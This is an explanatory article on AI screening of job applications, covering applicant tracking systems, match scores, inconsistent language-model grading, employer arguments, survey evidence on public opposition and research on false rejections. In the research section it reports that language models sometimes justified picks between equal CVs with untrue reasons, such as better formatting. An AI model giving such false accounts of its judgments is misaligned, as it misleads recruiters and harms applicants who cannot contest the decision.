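# Workers' opposition to AI screening of job applications

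## How AI screens job applications

AI screening is the use of software to score, rank, filter or reject job applications before a person reads them, or in place of a person. Employers mostly get it as a feature of their applicant tracking system, the database they use to receive and manage applications, which they buy or rent from a software company. The screening happens before applicants talk to a recruiter, so many of them never get that far.

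Many applicants object to AI screening. The *Introduction* to a March 2026 report on the practice by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists the main worries. People want to know when employers use automated tools and how those tools reach a result. They fear that ranking and filtering will reinforce social inequalities, and that they will lose a job because of an inaccurate output. Trade unions, civil society groups and parliamentarians have also raised concerns. How far these concerns are justified depends on what the software does with an application, and the term "AI screening" covers several different things.

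### One application, step by step

When an applicant uploads a CV, the applicant tracking system first parses the file, picking out the employers, dates, job titles and qualifications and storing each in its own field so that the employer can search and compare applications. An unusual layout can interfere with this. *1 in 3 recruiters admit AI tools is filtering out top talent*, an April 2026 release from the large British job site CV-Library, advises applicants to avoid text boxes, images and tables because AI tools struggle to interpret them.

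The application form also contains a few "kill questions", or knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK or holds a licence that the job requires. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers put these questions at the start, allow only yes or no answers, and automatically filter out anyone they could not employ. The ICO does not count the result as a "decision" in the legal sense, because the system applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person.

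Suppose twenty people drop out here. Software then compares the other 500 applications with the job description and gives each a match score, a number or grade for how well it fits the job. The campaign group Privacy International tested two such systems, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026, using free trials and invented applicants. Its *Humanless Resources?* describes how Manatal shows a percentage and Talenteria a mark out of ten, each with a short written summary. Talenteria gave one candidate 7 out of 10, with a summary saying that the candidate had under three years of relevant experience, short of a seven-year threshold for a higher score. Neither system showed how it had calculated the score from the CV.

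The recruiter can usually change what the software looks for. When the testers adjusted a criterion in Manatal, the page refreshed with new scores and a new list of recommended candidates, as Privacy International (2026) recorded in its technical annex. In one trial they added proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish to the criteria for a legal post. The candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV named no language qualification. (English was on the list and the CV was presumably in English, which may be all there is to it, but Manatal gave no explanation.)

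The next step depends on the employer. Some set a pass mark, and the system moves everyone below it to a reject folder. When Privacy International tested this feature on Talenteria with a pass mark of 6, every test candidate for a technologist post scored below 6, but the system moved only two to the reject folder. It did not move others with the same score as those two. Talenteria replied that it had since updated the product.

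Other employers set no pass mark, and the recruiter reads down the ranked list from the top and decides where to stop. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose software sorts candidates into green, amber and red. The manager was trained to review all of them, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

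If the recruiter finds enough people to interview among the first 60 of the 500 applicants, nobody opens the CV of the applicant ranked 300th. The software did not formally reject this applicant, because the employer set no pass mark and the applicant broke no rule. The recruiter can also truthfully report that a person chose the shortlist. But the applicant still lost the job because of a ranking that nobody checked. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with no meaningful human involvement, even though a manager clicked the button.

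Applicants can rarely tell which of these things happened to them, and the timing of a rejection reveals little. AI may have produced a rejection that arrives four minutes after midnight, but a yes/no question about work permits can trigger the same email without AI, or the employer may have already filled the post and closed the vacancy. A slow rejection may still follow from an AI score, since a recruiter may leave a low score for three weeks and then send all the rejections together.

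### Rules, trained models, language models and interviews

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British body for employers who recruit graduates and apprentices, distinguishes automation from AI in *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). It defines automation as the use of preset benchmarks or rules, and AI as systems that learn from data to scan, rank or filter more complex information. People who complain about AI screening often have both in mind.

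Fixed rules are the older and simpler technology. The employer sets a condition, such as having a work permit, a degree or a minimum mark in a numeracy test, and the computer applies it. The same answers always give the same result, and anyone at the firm can say why an applicant failed. Such rules are common in testing. In ISE's 2025 survey, 57% of numerical reasoning tests and 53% of situational judgement tests were fully automated.

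Nobody writes the criteria for a model trained on past hiring. The software company takes records of earlier applicants and an outcome, such as whom the employer hired or who stayed longest, and a statistical procedure finds which features of the applications went with good outcomes. A new applicant's score reflects how closely their application resembles those of earlier applicants with good outcomes. The method can pick up signs of ability that a recruiter would miss, but also the habits of the recruiters who made the earlier choices, because the records do not separate the two. Some tools fall between a written rule and a trained model. The ICO, for example, describes "fit" scores for which the recruiter sets the weights on features such as being adaptable or resourceful.

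Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, need no hiring records. The software sends the model the CV, the job description and an instruction to grade the match, and the model generates a grade in the same way that it generates any other text. Talenteria says on its website that it uses OpenAI's technology in its initial screening. This method is easy to set up and copes with unusual wording, but it can give the same CV different scores. Privacy International submitted one CV to ten identical Talenteria listings for a legal officer, under ten invented names, and the scores ran from 5.5 to 7.23. In a later round, with the pass mark at 6, two copies of the CV failed and the rest passed. A fixed rule would have given every copy the same score. The test was small and used a free trial, and Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model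 to GPT-5.

In an AI interview, software asks the questions, assesses the answers, or both. These interviews usually come after the CV stage and raise additional difficulties.

Real products combine these kinds of screening. Talenteria sells knockout questions, match scores and AI interviews together, and its knockout questions accept short written answers, which a model grades. Privacy International tested a question that asked which programming languages a candidate knew, and set the expected answer as Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, which included three of the five expected languages, but the system gave the answer one star out of four and the label "No match". Talenteria replied that employers should use such questions only for strict requirements like licences and work authorisation, but Privacy International did not find this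 advice on the page where recruiters set up the questions.

### Why employers use it

Employers' case for AI screening starts with the number of applications they receive. British employers received an average of 38 applications for each graduate vacancy in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3, according to ISE. In October, ISE (2026) published its newest figures, 141 per graduate role and 96 per apprenticeship. The graduate figure is the highest since the series began in 1991, but it is almost the same as the 2025 figure of 140, so the rise may have levelled off. The 2025 figures ranged from 69 applications per hire in the legal sector to 290 in retail, consumer goods and tourism (Tyler, 2026, *The application explosion*).

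ISE's respondents (155 in the 2025 survey) are mainly large employers, which attract more applicants than small ones. Other sources report different numbers but also show an increase. AMS, which runs recruitment for other companies, saw applications per graduate role rise from 47 in 2022 to 94 in 2025, according to figures ISE published. In the United States, Axios (2026) cites a recruiting firm's estimate of roughly 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Paddy Lambros, a former talent director at the investment firm Atomico, told Fortune (2025) that companies had approached his team after a sudden four- to fivefold jump in applications.

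Claire Tyler, who heads research at ISE, attributes the growth in applications to fewer graduate jobs, applicants who apply before deciding whether they want the role, AI tools that make a CV or covering letter quick to produce, and employers who dropped minimum grades to widen access. Some of the extra applications come from people applying to several roles at the same firm. There are therefore more applications than applicants, but the firm still has to process each application.

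In its strongest form, the argument for screening software is that it is fairer than what employers would do without it. Few would read every application with care. They could instead demand higher school grades, close the vacancy after the first few days, or let a tired recruiter skim the applications. Tyler warns that stricter academic filters and shorter application windows risk undermining equality and social mobility, whereas software applies the same criteria to every application. The ICO accepts much of this argument. In *Recruitment rewired*, the executive summary of its report, it says that automated tools can help employers process high volumes "consistently and quickly", and that members of the public were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs.

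The claim that employers lack the time to read applications is weaker than it sounds. The ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At three minutes each, a first reading would take 500 hours, which is more than twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, or five hours per hire. A firm that is about to pay someone a salary for several years could also pay for five hours of reading. Many firms would rather not, and they are entitled to weigh the cost, but their shortage of time is then the result of a budget decision. The argument is stronger for employers with 290 applications per post and high staff turnover than for a law firm with 69 per post.

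Screening software that follows fixed rules has the advantage of applying the same criteria to every applicant. A language model that gives one CV a score of 5.5 and an identical copy 7.23 lacks this advantage. Anyone who defends AI screening as consistent therefore needs to specify which kind of software they mean.

Employers who spoke to the ICO also reported faster hiring, more engaged candidates in the final stages and better staff retention. In ISE's 2025 survey, 94% of employers said that AI increased speed and efficiency, and 25% thought it cheaper than paying people to do the same work, up from 10% a year earlier. However, 71% preferred a more human-centred approach and 67% worried about bias. These were employers' own reports, and nobody had compared the applicants the software rejected with those it let through.

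### How common it is

Published figures for employers' use of AI in hiring in 2026 range from under half to over 90%, mainly because the surveys measured different things. The highest figure comes from a survey that the research firm Everest Group carried out for the employment agency ManpowerGroup. More than 90% of the businesses surveyed used AI for acquiring talent, and fewer than 5% reported "transformational" outcomes, according to WisBusiness' *ManpowerGroup report details AI use in talent acquisition, new challenges* (2026). The hiring platform IrishJobs found that nearly eight in ten employers in Ireland used AI somewhere in recruitment, according to RTÉ's *Nearly 8 in 10 employers using AI in recruitment*. They used it most often to write and publish job adverts, which doesn't involve screening applicants, and second most often to review applications and CVs.

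Hale (2026), in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*, reported in September that most firms had not started using AI to recruit. In October, the Singapore National Employers Federation found that nearly half of the employers who already use AI in personnel work use it for recruitment. The headline of Salim (2026), *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so*, correctly limits the figure to that group, but the title of the same web page applies it to all Singapore employers.

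Privacy International quotes an estimate that nine in ten employers use some form of automation to sort or exclude candidates. An employer would count even if its only automation were a yes/no question about work permits.

Only a few figures cover rejection itself. The background-checking company Zinc surveyed 1,000 human resources and recruitment staff in the UK, and 37% said that they automated rejections entirely. The ICO cites this figure, which may well include rejections by fixed rules rather than AI. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use such tools, and judged that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, although most of the employers it spoke to thought otherwise. Because of how the ICO chose them, these employers don't represent employers in general. ISE's 2025 survey of graduate recruitment is more detailed and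 suggests less automation. Systems running on AI alone handled 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests, and people still ran almost all in-person interviews and group exercises. But 62% of the employers expected to use AI in recruitment in future.

Together, the surveys support the claim that most large employers now use AI somewhere in hiring, but not the claim that AI rejects most applicants. Nearly all the sponsors sell recruitment services or represent employers, and those selling services have some reason to make AI look either unavoidable or inadequate without their services.

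### What recruiters and candidates told CV-Library

Unusually, CV-Library's April 2026 survey covered both sides of hiring, with 424 recruiters and employers and 1,067 candidates across the UK (Salivio, 2026, *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates*).

Of the recruiters, 83% used AI to speed up hiring and 28% relied on it to manage high volumes of applications, but only 36% said it did make hiring faster. (The law firm Browne Jacobson cites a LinkedIn survey in which 89% of recruiters agreed that AI cuts the time it takes to fill a vacancy, so the results seem to depend heavily on who runs the survey and how they word the question.) They rated AI best at writing job descriptions (63%) and at tasks such as scheduling interviews (38%). They had much less confidence in its ability to judge people, with 72% saying that it struggles to identify cultural fit and 55% that it is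 poor at assessing soft skills.

Thirty-five per cent of the recruiters surveyed said that when they used AI, they missed out on top talent because the process lacked human intuition. Twenty-seven per cent said strong applications were being filtered out before the interview stage, and 20% reported a decline in the overall quality of candidates.

Among the candidates, 53% believed AI had rejected one of their applications without a human reviewing it, including 64% of Generation Z, the youngest group. Unfair rejection was one of the biggest frustrations of job hunting for 46% of candidates, and 40% had abandoned or considered abandoning an application because the employer used AI.

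CV-Library is a job site that makes its money from recruitment. It published the results in a press release that asked for links, and its chief executive used them to argue that good recruiters use AI to support human intuition, not replace it. The numbers could still be accurate, but they are based on recruiters' impressions. Most recruiters who say that strong applications disappear have not gone back through the rejected ones to check, and 27% is about 115 people. Their complaint still carries some weight because they are describing a fault in a process they run themselves.

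Candidates are in a worse position to know, since they see neither the score nor the list. CV-Library advises employers that candidates often overestimate how much AI a company uses. Some of the 53% will have been rejected by a fixed rule, or by a recruiter who looked at the CV for ten seconds. Others will have ranked around 300th, so they were right that nobody read their application, even if no software marked it as rejected.

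## What the 2026 polls measured

### Burnham's complaint and the industry's replies

At the end of July 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, complained on the careers podcast *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future* about how employers hire, mainly about job interviews on Zoom or Teams. "How does a young person shine in that situation?" he asked, according to The News International's *Zoom interviews fail young job seekers* (2026). He spoke more briefly about AI. In the longer quotation in Futurescot's *Scottish recruitment tech platform boss says Burnham confused over AI hiring practices*, he mentions AI sifting CVs, says that hiring since the pandemic doesn't feel as if it is becoming fairer, and refers to his own children's difficulties. Neither article quotes him asking employers to give up AI screening, although Martyn Redstone, head of responsible AI at Warden AI, wrote on ConservativeHome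 that he did.

The Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC), which represents British recruiters, replied within a week and partly agreed with Burnham. Maxine Bligh, its chief membership and innovation officer, said that new technology must not come at the expense of fairness and transparency, but called AI tools "helpful, even essential" for large volumes of applications. She advised recruiters to "go digital where it matters and human where it counts", but this doesn't specify which stages should be digital and which human. An employer who lets software rank 500 CVs and then meets the top ten in person could claim to follow the advice, and so could an employer who reads all 500.

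Charles Hipps, chief executive of Oleeo, disagreed with Burnham more directly. Oleeo makes applicant tracking software with AI features for customers including NHS trusts and police forces. *Oleeo chief defends AI screening as 2.5 jobseekers chase each vacancy* (Young, 2026) reports his argument that recruiters were making quick decisions from job titles and qualifications long before AI, and that without the software they would face the same volume of applications with fewer tools. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks hiring used to be fair, but it doesn't help an applicant who was once read carelessly and now gets an unexplained score. Hipps said that unexplained scores would worry him too.

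As evidence, Hipps cited the technology company Sopra Steria, which had more than 1,100 applications to review. He said AI halved the screening time, with 90% "alignment" to expert human judgement. Young does not define alignment, and the figure means little unless readers know how many applicants the experts would have passed. If they would have passed 110 out of 1,100, a program that rejected everybody would also match their decisions 90% of the time. Hipps added that good software can rank applicants by priority without filtering anyone out, but a low enough rank can have the same effect as a rejection.

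Euan Cameron, who runs the Glasgow screening company Willo, told Futurescot that Burnham was confusing two issues. He said young people are out of work because there are too few entry-level jobs, however employers choose among applicants. Young cites official figures showing 2.5 unemployed people for every vacancy in March to May 2026, so most applicants would be unsuccessful even if a thoughtful person read every CV. Better screening would not create more jobs, though it could change who gets them, which matters a great deal to the applicants concerned.

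### The YouGov poll

On 30 July the polling company YouGov asked British adults whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for employers to use artificial intelligence (AI) "to help narrow down ...". The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that 64% said it was unacceptable and 26% acceptable, leaving about 10% who chose neither. Acceptance was higher among people in middle-class households (30%) than in working-class ones (20%). Pollsters define class by the occupation of the household's main earner.

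YouGov also asked how people would want to be interviewed if they had an interview tomorrow, and 70% chose face to face, 16% video and 6% telephone. This question was about Burnham's other complaint and didn't measure views on AI, since a video call normally has a person at the other end.

TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, published a week later, gives the sample as 4,926 adults in Great Britain. The headline overstates the poll, because a sample of adults includes pensioners and others who may not have applied for a job in decades, as well as the managers who do the hiring. The headline also refers only to employers' plans, but some employers already use AI in hiring. In the Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 31% of 506 British businesses with more than ten staff already used AI in personnel work or recruitment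 in April. TechRadar added that the tide is turning against AI in hiring, but a single poll can't show a change in opinion.

The 64% figure is fairly reliable. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who took part. With p at 0.64 and n at 4,926, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points either way, giving a range of 62.7% to 65.3%. The class difference is also too large to be due to chance. The 30% and 20% average out at 26% only if there were about six middle-class respondents for every four working-class ones, and for groups of that size the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 2.4 points.

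However, YouGov surveys members of its online panel, who earn points for taking part, and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Weighting adds some random error. In *AI and Employment* (2024), a survey of 1,066 American adults, YouGov reported a margin of error of 4.3 points, while the formula for a simple random sample gives at most 3.0. A proportional increase would widen the British margin from 1.3 points to about 1.9.

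The formula doesn't cover the other errors of an online panel. People who answer surveys for points may feel differently about software from people of the same age and class who don't. If they are more at ease with computers, as seems likely, the poll understates the opposition. But the panel might also attract people who are out of work and have had many recent rejections, in which case the poll overstates it. The respondents also answered on the day newspapers reported a prime minister's criticism of AI screening. The majority would disappear only if these errors added up to more than 14 points in one direction, which seems unlikely.

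Official statistics also show distrust of AI, without relying on an open panel. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's statistics office, surveyed 3,510 adults. It picked households at random from among people who had taken its earlier surveys, and 40% responded, so this method has gaps too. 38% of adults thought AI brings more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, and only 7% would trust AI with decision-making in business. This rise supports TechRadar's claim of a turning tide better than the YouGov poll does, though the ONS asked about AI in general, not about hiring.

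### Four kinds of pushback

"Hitting back" could mean at least four things. People may disapprove of AI screening. They may withdraw, by abandoning an application or avoiding an employer. They may adapt, for instance by using a chatbot to write a CV that will get a high match score. Or they may challenge the practice through the courts, a union or politics. YouGov measured only disapproval, which has little effect on an employer unless it leads people to withdraw, adapt or challenge the practice.

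Opposition to AI screening often doesn't show in jobseekers' behavior. In its survey release on Onrec, CV-Library quotes a jobseeker named Simon, who at first stayed away from interviews on AI platforms. After three months without a job, he concluded that if AI was going to be a gatekeeper, "I may as well use it". He still disapproved, but an employer who saw only his later applications would find no sign of an objection.

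Surveys of applicants give some idea of how many withdraw or adapt. In Britain, 30% of jobseekers told the recruitment software company Greenhouse that they had dropped out of a hiring process over an AI interview, according to Digital Today. The recruitment firm Omni surveyed 739 British candidates, and IT Brief UK reports that 47% had used AI to support their applications, while 42% trusted recruitment by people more than recruitment with AI. Many people use AI to improve their CVs because it is quick, and would do so even if recruiters read every application themselves, so using it isn't necessarily a protest.

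It would therefore be a mistake to tell employers that 64% of applicants will stay away, or to tell legislators that 64% of the public want a ban. A person can find something unacceptable for an employer to do and still apply, or still think that the law should leave it alone. (Plenty of people would call it unacceptable not to reply to an applicant at all, and few of them want to make it illegal.)

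### How the answer depends on the question

The best evidence on how wording changes the result dates from December 2022, weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, when Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, surveyed 11,004 US adults about two stages of hiring. In the resulting report, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 41% opposed employers using AI to review job applications, 28% favoured it and 30% were not sure. Asked about AI making the final hiring decision, 71% were opposed and 7% in favour.

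Pew also found that 66% of respondents would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Only 41% opposed AI reviewing applications, so at least a quarter did not oppose the practice but would rather not go through it. Perhaps they thought that employers were entitled to use it, or the vaguer phrase "hiring decisions" made them think of the final choice.

YouGov's phrase "help narrow down" describes something close to Pew's reviewing of applications. Opposition was 41% in Pew's survey and 64% in YouGov's, but this gap isn't a reliable measure of change over time, because the surveys took place in different countries and many more of Pew's respondents were undecided. Among those who took a side, 59% were against in Pew's survey and 71% in YouGov's, which reduces the difference from 23 points to 12. Some of the remaining difference may be a real change since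 2022, but the surveys can't show how much.

The class difference looks more dependable, because it appears in both countries. In Pew's survey, 38% of Americans with high incomes favoured AI reviewing applications, compared with 29% of those with middle incomes and 20% of those with low incomes. Neither survey explains the pattern. People with higher incomes may be more likely to have hired staff and to remember how many CVs they had to read, or they may expect the AI to score them well.

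In the American survey, 75% of people with jobs opposed AI making the final decision, compared with 65% of those without. If British workers differ from other adults in the same way, YouGov would have found a higher figure by polling only workers, and TechRadar's headline understates their opposition.

Pew found that 43% of people who had heard a lot about AI in hiring favoured its use on applications, against 21% of those who had heard nothing. This is consistent with some supporters' expectation that objections to AI screening will fade as people get used to it. However, people with degrees were more likely to have heard about AI in hiring, so the difference may come partly from their backgrounds rather than from what they had heard. Even those who had heard a lot were about evenly split.

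A more recent British survey found less outright opposition than YouGov did. ThriveMap, a company that sells assessments for job applicants, asked whether AI was a fair way to screen and select candidates. The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select* reports that 49% called it unfair and 22% called it fair. Among people aged 18 to 24, 51% called it unfair, close to the overall figure, compared with 66% of those over 55. The article gives no sample size, and ThriveMap has an interest in how employers assess people, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than YouGov's.

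### AI as such, or AI without a person

YouGov did not ask whether a recruiter's involvement would have changed respondents' answers, but ThriveMap offered human involvement as an option. In its survey, 41% wanted humans alone to screen and select candidates, 32% thought that AI could support the decision if humans were involved, and 14% were happy for AI to make the decision. Slightly more people therefore accepted AI in some role (46%) than rejected it altogether (41%).

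Many respondents may not have realized that the word "help" in YouGov's question implied a person was still involved. *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which Revealing Reality produced for the ICO, reports on online focus groups with 33 job seekers. Revealing Reality notes that participants generally knew little about how automated decisions work and often thought of a decision as either human or fully automated. Someone who thinks this way pictures a machine rejecting applicants when told that AI helps to narrow them down.

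The ICO's remark that people were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs rests on the same focus groups and appears to conflict with the poll. Participants were warier of online behavioural assessments, according to *You're hired*, a summary of the research by the law firm Burges Salmon. They worried most about decisions made without human involvement and the amplifying of existing biases, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. Thirty-three people are too few to show what share of the country agrees, but they had time to discuss particular uses, while poll respondents answer in a few seconds. Filtering CVs may also have suggested a check on qualifications, where "artificial intelligence" suggests something stranger.

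Hipps would say this supports his complaint that critics have an outdated picture of software that rejects people without explanation, but that picture is sometimes accurate. When a recruiter stops partway down a ranked list, the software has helped a person narrow the list, as in YouGov's question, and nobody has read the remaining applications. Respondents who ignored the word "help" may have understood the practice better than those who found it reassuring.

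The reasons people gave Pew also suggest that their main objection is the absence of a person. Of those who would not want to apply, 44% said that AI would overlook the human side of an applicant or that they preferred a human touch. A bartender in her fifties doubted that AI would see that she was sociable and could do several things at once. Another 10% mentioned design flaws, such as too much reliance on keywords, and only 3% specifically mentioned bias or discrimination. Among Americans overall, 47% thought AI would do better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would do worse. But 44% thought AI would do worse at seeing potential in someone who doesn't quite fit the job description, and 17% thought it would do better.

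In a 2026 survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 25% of the British public agreed that more use of AI would lead to a more diverse and inclusive workforce, and 45% disagreed. Among employers, 54% agreed.

Some people also appear to object to AI in hiring regardless of who makes the final decision. The job site Totaljobs surveyed 2,002 British workers some time after ChatGPT's release. Its *AI in recruitment* reports that 84% did not want AI even to help with the decision after an interview, when a person has normally met the candidate. Workplace Insight's *People don't trust artificial intelligence on decision making ability in recruitment* reports that only 36% favoured AI screening of CVs before a human recruiter made a shortlist. The 36% figure is weak evidence of opposition to screening in particular, because the same share favoured using AI to remove biased language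 from job adverts, which few people would consider harmful. By comparison, Browne Jacobson reports that 62% felt uncomfortable applying where AI runs the entire process.

Most people also disapprove of applicants using AI. In YouGov's *Do you think it is or is not okay for candidates* (2024), 70% of 3,607 British adults thought it was not okay for candidates to fill out job applications using AI, and 14% thought it was. This suggests that the public doesn't simply side with applicants against employers. People may dislike AI in hiring whoever uses it, or they may see a machine-written application as a kind of cheating, in which case we could infer little from this poll about their views on software that reads applications.

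General distrust of AI must account for part of the 64%. In June 2026, 32% of adults told the ONS that they would not trust AI to carry out any task, and presumably few of them would make an exception for CVs. That share is not far below the 41% in ThriveMap's survey who want AI kept out of hiring decisions entirely. If these figures are roughly right, between a third and two-fifths of British adults object to AI as such, and most of the other opponents in YouGov's poll object to AI that works without a person, or that they believe does.

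This division is inferred from surveys with different samples and wording. A pollster could test it by splitting one sample at random and asking half about software that ranks applications before a recruiter reads them in full, and the other half about software that rejects applicants without a recruiter looking at them. If far fewer people opposed the first kind, employers could win over many opponents by having someone read the applications. If the gap were small, employers could not use the software without losing the approval of most of the public.

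## The objection that good applicants are rejected

Many of the Americans in Pew's survey expected AI to miss the potential of an unusual applicant, and over a quarter of CV-Library's recruiters believed that strong applications were already disappearing. Set out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. AI screening makes false rejections, meaning that it rejects some applicants who could have done the job well.
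2. It makes more of them than the employer's realistic alternative would, or it makes worse ones.
3. Employers should not use a screening method with this fault.

If all three are true, employers should not use AI screening.

Screening software rejects some good applicants, but so does every other selection method, so the objection depends mostly on whether the alternative would reject fewer. The owner of a small firm with 30 applications can read them all, but a retailer with 290 applications per post might otherwise rely on a tired recruiter, raise the minimum grade or close the vacancy after two days.

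The claim about what employers should do also needs an argument, because an employer with one post and 50 suitable applicants can overlook 20 of them and still hire someone good. The mistake does the employer almost no harm, while the 20 applicants lose their chance at the job. Anyone who makes this objection therefore has to show that employers are harmed too, as they are when suitable people are scarce, or argue that employers owe applicants a competent assessment.

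### What makes a rejection false

Validity is how well a selection method measures or predicts what the job requires. Instead of validity, software companies sometimes report how often their software agrees with recruiters. The head of Oleeo, for example, cited 90% "alignment" with expert judgement. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, consider this a poor standard because recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions. Software that agreed with a bad recruiter 100% of the time would repeat all of that recruiter's mistakes.

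Job performance is a better standard, but an employer sees only the performance of the people it hires. To count false rejections directly, a firm would have to hire a batch of applicants it had rejected and wait a year, which few firms would agree to. Researchers use substitutes instead. Some write pairs of CVs in which one candidate is plainly better, so they know the right answer in advance. Others follow real applicants to the interview and see who gets an offer. Interviewers also make mistakes, but they have more to go on than a CV.

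### A worked example

Suppose a firm receives 500 applications, 50 of them from suitable applicants. Its recruiter has time to read 100, chosen at random, and about 10 of those come from suitable applicants. The recruiter recognises 80% of them and shortlists 8. The other 42 suitable applicants miss out, 2 because the recruiter misjudged them and 40 because nobody read their applications. Software that identifies only 60% of suitable applicants but processes all 500 applications would shortlist 30 suitable applicants and wrongly reject 20.

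These numbers are hypothetical, and the result changes with them:

| Method | Suitable applicants on the shortlist | Suitable applicants who miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads 100, recognises 80% | 8 | 42 |
| Recruiter reads 500, recognises 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Software reads 500, recognises 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Software reads 500, recognises 10% | 5 | 45 |

If the software recognises more than 16% of the suitable applicants, it finds more of them than a recruiter who reads only 100 of the 500 applications. It would need to recognise more than 80% to do better than a recruiter who reads all 500 with the same care.

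*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a study of hiring for software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that speed, one recruiter could read all 500 CVs in a little over four hours. But a recruiter reading that quickly may not recognise 80% of the suitable applicants. At 50%, the recruiter would shortlist 25 suitable applicants, again fewer than the software would.

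The example also leaves out the unsuitable applicants who get through. Suppose the recruiter and the software each wrongly pass 10% of them. The recruiter, who reads 100 applications, passes 9 unsuitable applicants along with the 8 suitable ones, so 47% of the shortlist is suitable. The software passes 45 along with its 30, so 40% of its shortlist is suitable. If the firm can interview only 17 people and picks them at random from the software's shortlist, it meets about 7 suitable applicants, one fewer than with the recruiter. To meet more suitable applicants than it would with the recruiter, the firm would have to interview more people, or the software would have to rank applicants well enough that its top 17 are better than the rest of its shortlist. When interviews are scarce, an unsuitable applicant who gets one takes it from somebody else, so the number of unsuitable applicants the software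 passes matters as well as the number of suitable ones it rejects.

### Tests with invented CVs

Castleman and colleagues measured how well language models recognise the better of two candidates. They took 186 job adverts from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and used AI to write CVs that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing up to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding up to three preferred ones. Nine language models compared the CVs in pairs and could pick one or decline to choose.

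When the candidates differed by three qualifications, most of the models picked the better one over 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better candidate in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which AI had written the CVs. GPT-5 did so in 83% or 90% of pairs, and GPT-4o Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in only 50% or 59%. The second test is probably closer to real hiring for popular jobs, where many applicants have similar qualifications.

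For the median model, 93% of errors were failures to choose between the two candidates, and 7% were picks of the weaker one. This is reassuring if a recruiter then looks at the undecided pairs, but software that has to rank 500 applicants must put one of the two higher, and may do so for an irrelevant reason. The researchers also tested pairs with equal qualifications, where the right answer was to choose neither. Most models still picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs, and sometimes gave an untrue reason, such as better formatting when the two CVs were formatted similarly.

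On anonymised real CVs, the models' accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. But all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better, so an employer using a current model should expect better results. Applicants usually can't tell which model an employer's software uses.

A candidate's result can also depend on how the CV presents the same facts. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's CV: one in plain bullet points, one wordier, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of an AI writing tool, and one imitating the garbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a file. Language models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in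 pairs.

The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78% of the time. But switching both candidates' CVs from bullet points to another style changed the result of 29.6% of its comparisons. Across the six models, this share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. In a closer test of one model, garbled layout changed 47% of results and extra wordiness changed 25%.

These rates are less serious than they sound, because a result counts as changed even if a tie becomes a narrow preference, a fifth of the pairs were candidates of the same standard, and a change can correct a mistake. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the best commercial products may be more consistent. Chen and Xiao also tried two simple keyword-matching methods, which changed only 4% and 5% of their results. Those methods had an unfair advantage, because the researchers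 kept most of the key phrases the same in every version. Despite their consistency, they gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested newer models and found that the form of the question also matters. They prepared 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, including software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon, again by removing or adding known qualifications. Four models with freely downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged each CV 20 times.

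Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's CV an average of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three of the required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones. When the researchers asked for a pass or fail, the model passed every version every time. When given a checklist of qualifications, the models detected a missing requirement between 26% and 87% of the time. Passing underqualified applicants doesn't directly reject anyone, but when interviews are scarce, suitable applicants lose places to them.

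The models also used different scales. The pass mark that best matched a model's own pass-or-fail verdicts was 53 for one and 73 for two others. If an employer keeps a pass mark of 60 while the software company replaces the underlying model, some applicants will get a different result even though their CVs and the job haven't changed.

When the models compared two CVs, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often, and both it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. Software companies can avoid this by scoring each CV separately, or by running each comparison again with the order reversed and treating contradictory results as a tie.

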